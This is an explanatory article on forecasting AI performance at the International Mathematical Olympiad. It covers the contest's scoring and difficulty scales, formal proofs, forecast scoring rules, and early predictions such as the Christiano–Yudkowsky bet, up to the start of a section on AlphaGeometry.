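# Forecasting how many olympiad mathematics problems language models can solve

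## The contest, its problems and how their difficulty is rated

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. Romania hosted the first one in 1959, and more than 100 countries now take part, according to the IMO, each with a team of up to six. The 2026 contest in Shanghai had a record 117 teams and 666 contestants, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Since 2019, researchers, bettors and forecasters have also used the IMO to test artificial intelligence, and have tried to predict how many of its six problems an AI system would solve. Many of the later forecasts concern large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write text by training on vast amounts of it. Such forecasts are easier to make and judge if one knows what counts as a solution and how hard the six problems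 are likely to be.

### Six problems, 42 points

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may use only writing and drawing instruments. The problems are supposed to be new. Participating countries submit proposals that no other competition has used, a committee in the host country shortlists some of them, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, picks the final six. New problems are useful for testing AI systems because a model that finished training before the contest cannot have seen the problems or their solutions.

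Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Markers from the host country, called coordinators, agree on the scores with each team's leaders, using a marking scheme that the Jury approved before the contest. Partial credit is scarce. Evan Chen, a US team coach who helped mark the fifth problem (P5) in 2024, recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written as vEnhance (2025), that most scripts on it earned 0, 1 or 7. Because scores are nearly all-or-nothing, people can sum up a performance by counting solved problems, where "solved" normally means all seven points.

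The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. IMO algebra mostly involves equations, inequalities and functions with unusual properties. Number theory deals with whole numbers and divisibility, and geometry with triangles and circles. Combinatorics covers counting, arrangements and strategies, and its problems often need little background knowledge. P5 of 2024 is an example. A snail wants to get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Each time the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top, remembering what it has seen. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

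By custom, P1 and P4 are the easiest problems, P2 and P5 are of medium difficulty, and P3 and P6 are the hardest. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI notes that the 2024 scores fit this pattern: most contestants solved P1 and P4, about a third got full marks on each of P2 and P5, and very few solved P3 or P6. But the Jury has to estimate difficulty before any student has tried the problems, and it can misjudge it. During the 2025 contest, Chen wrote a full solution to P3 within an hour and realised that the problem was far easier than the Jury had expected. In 2026, five of the six British contestants got full marks on P5 and only two did on P2, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

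### Why a gold medal is a moving target

The Jury fixes the medal boundaries after the marking. The regulations limit medals to half the contestants, unless two-thirds of the Jury agrees to go higher, and call for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve, whatever score that takes. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 the Jury has voted on charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the scores behind them, so that leaders are less tempted to vote for boundaries that help their own students. In 2026 it chose boundaries that gave 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes, so a little over half the contestants won medals.

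As a result, the gold cut-off varies widely in points. The IMO's *Results* list it as 24 in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, which by Burnham's count was enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025; the other seven required five. In 2026, one British student won gold with exactly the cut-off score of 29, from four complete solutions and one point on P6. Without that point, the student would have won silver. In 2025, 45 contestants tied on 35 points, so a cut-off one point higher would have reduced the number of golds from 72 to 27.

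"An AI system will win gold" is therefore partly a forecast of how well the student contestants will do. If a paper suits AI systems but is hard for students, gold is easier for a system to win, and in the opposite case a stronger system can miss it. A forecast of the number of problems solved doesn't depend on the students' results, but it still depends on the mix of subjects, styles and difficulty among the six problems, which nobody outside the contest knows in advance.

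### Answers, proofs and formal proofs

Many mathematics contests ask only for a final answer. The one AI developers cite most is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). This US contest has 15 questions in three hours, according to AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*. A 2017 question asks how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. The answer is 501. A person or computer program marking the question only has to compare numbers, so a contestant who guessed from a pattern gets the same credit as one who understood why the answer is correct.

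The IMO asks for proofs. The very first IMO problem, which Scholes (1998), in *IMO 1959*, reproduces with a one-line solution, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) never simplifies, for any natural number n. The solution is the identity

3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1.

Any number that divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction must also divide the left side, and therefore 1, so the two share no factor above 1. Checking a million values of n would earn no points, because the claim covers every n.

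Some IMO problems also ask for a number or a formula. The answer to the snail problem, for example, is 3, which is small enough to guess. Burnham points out that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points. The difference between finding answers and writing proofs mattered a good deal for forecasts about LLMs, because the training that had made them good at mathematics by mid-2025 relied heavily on problems with short answers. A high AIME score was therefore weak evidence that a model could write proofs. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, covers both kinds of problem. According to Stanford AIMS's *MathArena*, the project checks the final answer where one exists, and judges grade proofs criterion by criterion.

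Proofs themselves come in two forms. Contestants write theirs in natural language, with ordinary words and symbols, and leave small steps to the reader. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. In Lean the heart of the 1959 problem becomes the statement

`Nat.gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1`

where "gcd" stands for greatest common divisor. The idea of the proof stays the same, but the author has to spell out for the machine why the identity settles the matter. That can be surprisingly awkward. A newcomer to a Lean forum, tsuki (2025), in *How to apply `gcd_dvd_iff_exists`*, had entered the identity for a close variant of the problem and could not get from there to the statement above, and so left the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. When Lacker (2020), in *1959 problem 1*, contributed the problem to Lean's library,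 the content came to about seven lines, and Lacker spent longer looking up the definition of "coprime" than solving the problem. Harder problems grow much longer. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) has a nine-line proof for this one and a proof of 1,310 lines for P6 of 1985.

A computer can check a formal proof, so no human marker has to judge whether a gap is serious. But someone has to translate the problem faithfully, and the solver has to write valid code as well as find the mathematics. *LEAP* (2026) describes 60 olympiad-style problems whose statements Lean experts translated and checked by hand. The model in its baseline tests could already solve these problems in words, and its main remaining obstacle was producing valid Lean. So a system's count of solved problems can depend on whether it has to answer in words or in Lean.

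### Chen's ratings

A problem's position on the exam roughly indicates its difficulty. For a finer measure, forecasters use the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which Chen (2019) introduced in a blog post, *MOHS hardness scale*, to help students choose practice problems. The scale runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, but in practice it stops at 50 because Chen reserves 55 and 60 for problems too long or too tedious for a timed exam. The guide to the scale, *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025), describes every step. AI forecasts mostly use five of them.

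| MOHS rating | Chen's label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very easy | The easiest problem that still meets the IMO's standards | 2019 P1 |
| 25 | Medium | Fits comfortably as P2 or P5; the lowest rating at which members of top teams might struggle | 2019 P2 |
| 35 | Tough | The most that P2 or P5 should be; also the most accessible P3s and P6s | 2019 P6 |
| 40 | Hard | Too hard for P2 or P5; no country should get full marks on it | 2017 P3 |
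| 50 | Brutal | The limit for a timed exam; perhaps fewer than five students solve it | 2020 P6 |

For example, P1 to P6 on the 2024 paper are rated 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40. These ratings let forecasters compare one year with another. But in the guide, Chen calls them personal opinion, includes a mock warranty disclaimer, and ends the discussion by telling readers not to take them seriously.

Chen cautions that the ratings count details towards difficulty, so a problem with no deep idea can still get a middling rating if its solution is long or full of traps. P4 of 2012, an equation about an unknown function, has no real trick, yet Chen rates it 15 because the case analysis is slow and easy to get wrong. The ratings also assume a well-trained student who knows the standard theorems but has not met some obscure result that would make the problem trivial. These conventions make sense for teenagers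 sitting an exam, but they have little to do with a machine that calculates without tiring and has been trained on a large part of the mathematical literature.

Chen uses contest statistics to rate difficulty, but warns that students get problems in threes, so a hard second problem lowers scores on the third. The standard example is the first day of the 2017 contest. Chen rates both P2 and P3 at 40, but their average scores were very different. P2, about a function satisfying f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy), averaged 2.304 out of 7. P3, in which a hunter chases an invisible rabbit, averaged 0.042, among the lowest averages on record.

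Chen thinks the average on P2 was too high because the marking scheme was generous, and students who had made almost no real progress got four or five points. Even in top countries, only about two team members in six solved it. P2 also used up students' time. P3 then looked frightening to those with little time left, and it offered almost no partial credit. Chen had solved P3 without paper in a shopping mall, and many students who later tried it on its own also solved it. Some of them think it should be rated only 35. The evidence is anecdotal, as Chen says, but it would be hard to explain the two averages by the mathematics alone. In other cases Chen follows the statistics. P1 of 2005 seemed easy, but its rating went up to 20 after the statistics showed that students from strong countries had missed it.

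Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a US company and online community for contest mathematics, has a coarser scale. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* run from 1 to 10, from primary-school word problems to the hardest olympiads, with one rating for each block of problems in a contest. AoPS Wiki's *International Mathematical Olympiad* rates IMO P1 and P4 at 6.5, P2 and P5 between 7.5 and 8, and P3 and P6 at 9.5. Epoch AI has combined the two scales by treating MOHS 5 to 15 as level 7, 20 to 35 as level 8, and 40 to 50 as level 9. This puts the AIME and the IMO on one scale, which is convenient for extrapolation, but it assumes that the difficulty of final-answer problems and proof problems can be compared directly, which was doubtful for LLMs in 2025.

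### Hard for people, hard for machines

Burnham suggests that all IMO problems require rigour and background knowledge, and that the harder ones also require some mix of abstraction, creativity and depth. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the problem's subject when working through formulas is not enough. Creativity means coming up with something new. Depth is the number of steps in the solution. A difficulty rating does not show which of these makes a problem hard. For example, a geometry problem that can be solved with pages of coordinate algebra has depth and little else, while a short combinatorics problem may depend on one strange idea. The hardest problems combine all three, with many steps that each need a new abstraction.

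Students find all of this hard, but for different reasons. Deep problems take them a long time, and they have four and a half hours for three problems. A computer can use brute force, reaching a solution by long calculation or by checking case after case, where a student would have to look for an idea. LLMs can also draw on knowledge that students lack. Burnham observed that they recognised a link between P3 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest in the IMO's format, and a niche topic called Gabriel graphs, which the organisers probably did not expect any contestant to know. In that case, the link was not enough to solve the problem. Chen jokes about an "infinite monkey theorem", by which some student will stumble on a short enough solution however tricky it is. A program that can make thousands of attempts ought to benefit from this effect more than any national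 team, provided it can identify which attempt is correct.

Models can also fail problems with low difficulty ratings. P1 of 2025 has a MOHS rating of 5, while the problem models handled best that year has a rating of 25. People solve P1 by noticing that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's tests, and attributes this to the models' weak spatial intuition.

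It is less clear how far difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI models diverge in general. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared the time that fast human solvers took on 50 computational problems with the amount of text that AI models generated per correct answer. For many models, human time accounted for about 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in machine effort (on logarithmic scales), even after the researchers excluded problems that a model usually failed. Success rates followed human time more closely when the researchers pooled the problems into groups. In the typical case, a simple exponential decay curve then explained 92 per cent of the variation. Pooling averages out the peculiarities of individual problems, but an IMO paper has only six problems, too few for this to happen.

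Other results are more discouraging. *M3Kang* (2026) compared AI models with young students on 114 problems and found no significant correlation between their performance, though many of the problems depend on pictures and none is close to olympiad level. The *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) found that models generally did worse on the hardest levels of university contest problems, but that results at level 4 did not follow the expected order. It suggests that models may do well on problems that people rate as hard because they require heavy calculation or recall. Models do seem to hold information about human difficulty, even though they often fail problems that look simpler than ones they solve. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings from the internal states of LLMs, with a correlation of about 0.88 on problems from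 a US school contest.

Human and machine difficulty match only loosely, so a forecaster does better to attach a probability to each problem. If they matched exactly, each system would solve every problem up to some MOHS rating and none above it, and a forecaster would only have to estimate that rating and count the problems up to it. Suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of solving an easy problem, 60 per cent for a medium one and 10 per cent for a hard one. On a standard paper, with two of each, the expected number solved is 2 × (0.95 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 3.3. If the Jury misjudges one hard problem and it turns out to be medium, the expected number rises to 3.8, even though the system hasn't changed.

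### Grading a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. A forecast of 70 per cent is not simply right or wrong, so forecasters use scoring rules to evaluate it. The two most common rules can each be calculated in one line.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time. Some writers add the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. The logarithmic score is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A q of 50 per cent gives a score of one bit and 25 per cent gives two, and lower is again better.

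Two forecasters asked whether an AI system will solve at least five problems at the next IMO might answer 70 per cent and 5 per cent.

| Forecast | Brier score if it does | Bits if it does | Brier score if it does not | Bits if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 4.32 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is r, the expected Brier score from announcing p is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p². The slope of that expression in p is 2(p − r), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = r. The expected logarithmic score is also best at p = r. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability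 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Differences in bits are also easy to interpret. The gap of 3.81 bits between the two forecasters, if the system succeeds, means that one of them gave success 14 times the probability that the other did.

A single event proves little about a forecaster's skill, since things with a 5 per cent chance happen one time in twenty. Scores become informative when averaged over many questions, but there is only one IMO paper a year. Conditional forecasts give a probability for an outcome only if some condition holds, such as the paper having no hard combinatorics problem. They leave even fewer forecasts to score, because nobody can score them when the condition fails.

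## 2019 to 2023: the first bets, made with almost no trend to extrapolate

In September 2019 Leonardo de Moura, the Microsoft researcher who created Lean, announced a project to build an AI system that could win gold at the IMO in *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019), a post on a forum for Lean users. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a member of the project's team, replied that the idea had seemed laughable when it came up at a conference that April. Buzzard had since begun to take it more seriously, because Lean users had found some IMO solutions easy to formalise and an algorithm for geometry problems already existed. Buzzard thought AI might solve the occasional problem, but still considered gold a very lofty ambition.

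A year later there was still nothing to measure, and de Moura said in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* that Lean would probably score zero if it entered the 2020 contest. Lean's library covered most of the first two years of a mathematics degree but lacked some elementary concepts that IMO problems use. The team planned to fill those gaps, extract general strategies from formal proofs of old problems, and train a system to search among the strategies much as chess and Go programs search among moves.

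### The rules of the Grand Challenge

Under the proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an AI system receives each problem translated into Lean and must return a formal proof that Lean can check within 10 minutes, about the time a human marker spends on a script. It gets no partial credit. Like a student, it has four and a half hours for each set of three problems, but it may use any amount of hardware. It can't consult the internet. Its developers must publish the code before the first day of the contest, in a form that others can easily run.

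Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, another founder, explained the choice of formal proofs in a discussion that Commelin (2019) started under the title *F2F*, short for "formal-to-formal". The founders wanted everyone to agree on the scoring in advance, and feared that human judges would lead to arguments after the contest. The 10-minute limit on checking was there because a program might find a proof by an enormous calculation that no person could follow. Selsam would have regarded a gold medal won that way more as a quirk of the test than as progress in AI. The limit restricts how long such a proof can be, though it doesn't rule out brute force.

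By 2021 Selsam was less attached to the rules. In *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, a thread begun by Rute (2021), Selsam conceded that the open-source rule might prove unworkable if the winning system was some organisation's only billion-dollar model. Selsam also expected the committee to accept a system that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Selsam insisted only on a new IMO paper, because success on old ones counted for little when developers could tune a system to them. Expectations were low. Scott Morrison, another participant, would have been extremely impressed by a single point out of 42.

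### One medal, several questions

The first large public forecast of an AI gold medal opened in March 2021 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), asks for a date, so each forecaster spreads probability over many years and the site reports the median. Because the AI must be open-source, forecasters have to consider both when someone will build a gold-medal system and when someone will release one to the public.

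Metaculus later ran a similar question without that condition. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) is about a model that the public can use, whether or not its developer publishes the code. In July 2025 the community estimate was 10 January 2026 for a public LLM and 21 June 2026 for an open-source system, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The gap of about five months is only a rough measure of how much the condition matters, since few people had answered the LLM question and the contest takes place only once a year. A median in January probably means forecasters were divided between the 2025 and 2026 contests.

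The open-source estimate also barely moved after AI systems reached gold-medal scores. In October 2024, the Metaculus median was July 2026, with the middle half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. A year later, after those scores, the median was 15 August 2026. Anyone who took that date as a forecast of when AI would be good enough for gold would have been more than a year late.

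Time limits change the question too. A system may be able to solve a problem but fail under contest rules because it needs three days. The Grand Challenge limits hours but not hardware, so a developer can compensate by running thousands of attempts in parallel, if the method allows it. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, suggested that the time limit was why the market's probability of a gold medal by the end of 2025 was only 70 per cent.

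With formal input, a system doesn't have to interpret English, but in 2021 Selsam said the Lean community was still a long way from being able to state geometry problems at all. Forecasting the Grand Challenge therefore partly meant forecasting how fast volunteers would extend Lean's library. The later AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, instead requires models to read the problems in the form that students see and write solutions that an expert panel can grade.

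These distinctions decided outcomes in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal scores by solving five problems in natural language. Participants in a Lean forum thread begun by Thaman (2025), *gdm claims gold medal*, agreed that the result did not meet the Grand Challenge's conditions, since the model was proprietary and its proofs were not in Lean. Some thought the committee might relax its rules, but Buzzard replied that it had absolutely intended to require formal provers and open-source methods. Struct's market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* was due to pay out if any AI won gold by the end of that year, but it listed the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources. Late trades put "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, probably because neither source had declared a winner. Manifold's market, which two people judged, resolved yes.

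### A forecast of 12.7 per cent

There were no IMO scores to extrapolate, but there were scores on easier mathematics tests. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley had published MATH, a collection of school contest problems that ask for a final answer. In August 2021 the best AI system got 6.9 per cent of them right. Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters at a company called Hypermind to predict the best MATH score as of 30 June in each of the next four years, and to make forecasts for three other benchmarks. They gave full probability distributions, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

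Their central forecasts for MATH were 12.7 per cent in 2022, 21 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure surprised Steinhardt at the time, and he would have guessed lower. But on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due, Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3 per cent. The forecasters had expected a gain of about six percentage points in the first year, and the actual gain was 43. The result was far outside the range they had given a 90 per cent probability. In the abstract of a talk that December, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

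Steinhardt considered some excuses for the forecasters. With 60 to 70 participants sharing the prize money, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, which may have been too little to motivate much effort. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be, and people who were good at geopolitical questions might have known too little about machine learning. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, around $2,500 to predict performance on MATH in 2026. They could make their distribution as wide as they liked, yet the 50.3 per cent reached in 2022 was still at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt thought machine learning researchers would probably have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, because Steinhardt had expected slower progress than those forecasters did, while being more optimistic than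 most colleagues.

One reader of Steinhardt's results offered a simpler explanation. When the forecasters made their predictions, people had tested only a couple of models on MATH, in a few ways. A model that scores 7 per cent might be far from understanding the problems, or it might understand many of them but keep making arithmetic mistakes, and the two cases call for very different forecasts. The reader suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after publication. On LAMBADA, a language test, they had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Forecasters who made that comparison would not have predicted Minerva's result, but they would have had reason to give a much wider distribution.

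The second year went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt made a personal forecast for the following June, and the eventual best score of 69.6 per cent fell at its 41st percentile. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better across MATH and a second benchmark. Steinhardt's method included listing possible improvements, such as a larger model or better prompting, and estimating how many points each might add. Steinhardt later attributed about eight points of the gain to training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions and about five to GPT-4's larger size. The list did not include training on more data, which later models did.

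Commenters also disagreed about whether to count scores achieved with code, which needed a separate forecast from scores achieved without it. One pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3 per cent on MATH by writing and running code. Another objected that the contests behind MATH ban calculators, and that a program can answer many AIME questions by trying a thousand possibilities.

Scores on the MATH benchmark had jumped in a single year, which gave IMO forecasters a reason to distrust very low probabilities. But nobody knew how to convert a score of 50 per cent on its short-answer questions into a number of solved olympiad problems.

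### Eight per cent against sixteen

The best-known early forecast of an IMO gold medal came out of an argument about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, looked for a near-term event that they would predict differently. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress and Yudkowsky expected more abrupt progress, which made an early gold medal seem more likely on Yudkowsky's view. Christiano first put the chance at 4 per cent, then raised it after looking up old problems and medal cut-offs.

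Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms after OpenAI announced a system that had proved some olympiad problems in Lean. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Yudkowsky's forecast was only that "the technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, and he refused to forecast whether anyone would publish such a system. The two looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that both would take a risk, but found none they could settle in time.

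In a second forecast, Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of the four contests. Everyone would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but Christiano fixed a rule in advance to avoid arguments. The hardest problem would be P6, or P3 if P6 was geometry or if P6 was algebra and P3 was combinatorics. The rule reflected Christiano's belief that geometry and algebra are easier for machines than combinatorics.

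The exception for algebra affected the result in 2024. A system solved P6, an algebra problem that nearly all the students failed to solve, but it did not solve P3, the combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under the rule. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was P6, the only one that the gold-medal systems missed. Christiano therefore lost the forecast about gold but was right that the hardest problem would go unsolved, at least by this definition.

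Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change two other forecasts. Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, would rise from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent. The probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to powerful AI, would rise from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, because a gold medal so soon would suggest that progress depended more on whether people made a serious engineering effort and less on the slow, predictable growth of models. It would also be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, because Christiano thought they understood the near future well enough for surprise to be justified.

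A silver or bronze medal would not change any of this. Christiano thought one of those was much more likely, at perhaps 20 per cent, though he had not considered the number carefully.

These are large changes to base on one school contest, and Christiano also listed reasons for caution. The forecast tested an intuition about a field in which he had never worked. It was a weak test of extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and of predicting progress in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Yudkowsky similarly complained that the IMO was not where their views differed most. Yudkowsky had first named events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any AI catastrophe, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but none of them could be settled as soon as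 a contest in 2025.

### One bit or an eighth of a bit

Christiano proposed to settle the bet in credibility instead of money, using the logarithmic score. The winner gains the difference in bits. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none does, Christiano gains

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. The sizes differ because both forecasters thought gold unlikely. A failure would surprise neither of them, so it could hardly show which one understood the matter better.

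The bet is still fair in the sense that each side expects to gain from it. Yudkowsky's probabilities give him an average gain of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's give him an average gain of 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. At that rate, either of them would need twenty or more independent bets of the same kind to gain one bit on average, and Christiano said that a bigger portfolio would have been better.

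Someone who trusted the two equally and then reweighted them by these scores would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, and Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's without one. Christiano at first wrote that people should reweight them this way. A commenter thought the adjustment was far too strong, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and suggested factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano agreed that a few hours' thought about olympiads is poor evidence about someone's overall view of AI, and moved the recommendation to a footnote.

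Other readers thought both forecasts were too low. One commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16 per cent, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. Another guessed 30 per cent, on intuition. When the Manifold market opened, one trader pushed the price of gold down from 58 to 40 per cent and thought it was still too high. That price was several times higher than either man's forecast, but a new play-money market is weak evidence, and few traders wanted to tie up their stake for almost four years to correct a mistake.

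### Problems that only look hard

The best objections in the comments concerned how Christiano judged a problem's difficulty for a machine. He had used its position in the exam as a guide, with some adjustment for its subject. One commenter doubted that the IMO's organisers cared whether their problems were hard for machines as well as people, and gave as an example P3 of 2005, which asks for a proof of an inequality in three variables. A program can prove many such inequalities by rewriting the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which can't be negative, and with the right tool in Lean the proof might take one line. The commenter therefore thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem, as Christiano had defined it, than to win gold.

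Christiano accepted much of this. An inequality of this kind had perhaps a 2 to 3 per cent chance of appearing in the hardest position in any one year, because more students had learned to solve them mechanically and the Jury had become wary of them. Over four contests, that comes to about 10 per cent. If a serious effort then had an even chance of solving the problem, this route alone would contribute about 5 per cent, more than the 4 per cent Christiano had given to all routes together. Christiano left the forecast unchanged, but said that if an AI succeeded in that way, it would be fair to count this against the forecast, more as a general forecasting error than as a mistake about AI. Better definitions might have favoured combinatorics more strongly, or let someone who had not seen any machine results pick the problem.

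A second commenter argued the opposite, that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. The commenter had won an IMO silver medal in 2016 and had recently sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO. According to the commenter, the IMO Jury accepts problems that can be solved by brute force if the calculation would take a good student more than a few hours, but a program could still do such a calculation. Most geometry problems become systems of polynomial equations when given coordinates, and existing software could probably solve those in 2022 if someone translated the text into equations.

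If each day's paper contains one geometry problem, the geometry solver earns 14 points. To have a chance of gold, the system must also solve one algebra or number theory problem and the easiest combinatorics problem, which the commenter thought would more likely than not be within reach by 2024. Special-purpose programs could also solve some of the algebra and number theory problems.

The 2015 paper was the commenter's best example. P3 and P4 were geometry problems that a program could attack with coordinates. P1 was easy combinatorics, P2 asked for whole-number solutions to a condition, and P5 was an equation for an unknown function. A program built for these types might have scored 35 points, enough for gold, without coming close to solving P6, a hard combinatorics problem. P3's position on the paper should have made it one of the two hardest problems, but its style made it one of the easiest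 for such a program.

Christiano called this quite plausible, and agreed that geometry and three-variable inequalities were nearly guaranteed points. Christiano thought they might be enough for gold in a year like 2015, but that in a typical year a system would still face problems it could not solve. Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano explained that the forecast for gold had gone up to 8 per cent because four problems are sometimes enough for gold, and a developer had four contests in which to get a favourable paper. Christiano was more confident of a narrower claim, that the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard type, would be very hard for machines.

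The jury member's argument was a good reason to expect more than 8 per cent, though it described a collection of special solvers that nobody had yet assembled. It also implied that a forecast should depend on which problems the Jury chose, but each man gave a single number, which could not vary with that choice.

### How the bet ended

The bet's wording left some questions open, which traders on Manifold tried to settle. They noted that Christiano had agreed to accept a win by a system working in either Lean or ordinary language. In early 2025 they argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 paper. One trader thought it should count if the developer could show that the model had never seen those problems. According to Manifold, Christiano decided that only the 2025 contest now mattered, because the bet required an AI built before the contest it took.

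After the gold-medal results of July 2025, the market rose to 93 per cent, though one commenter was not yet sure that the results met the bet's standards. Christiano confirmed that they did and the market resolved yes, which gave Yudkowsky the one bit. Another commenter said it was by then hard to remember which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

### The 2022 tournament

A few months after Christiano and Yudkowsky published their forecasts, a larger and more varied group answered a similar question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. The experts came from several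 fields, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

The tournament encouraged more thought than a comment thread does. Hadshar describes four stages in which forecasters worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. One of the questions was when an AI would win gold at the IMO.

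The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal by July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 per cent. The Institute generally reports group forecasts as medians. The experts' forecast almost exactly matched Christiano's, while the superforecasters' was less than a third of his.

The figures were low even though Minerva's score on MATH came out while the tournament was still running. The superforecasters at first put only a 5 per cent chance on any system scoring above 55 per cent on that benchmark by 2024, apparently because many had not yet heard of Minerva, and they later raised their forecasts. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate future progress. But a forecaster could accept that warning for MATH and still doubt that it applied to the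 IMO, where no AI was known to have come close to a medal as of October 2022.

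## 2024: four problems solved, and the first evidence that style matters

The first AI system to do well on IMO problems was Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues introduced in January 2024 in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. It could solve only geometry problems, which the jury member in Christiano's comments had expected to suit machines. That July, the company tried a full IMO exam, using an improved AlphaGeometry for geometry and a new system called AlphaProof for everything else, and the two systems solved four of the six problems.

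### Adding points to a diagram

Many geometry proofs depend on a point that is not in the problem statement. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and we want to prove that its angles at B and C are equal. If D is the midpoint of BC, triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so their angles at B and C are equal. Thinking of D is the hard part, because there are infinitely many points one could add.

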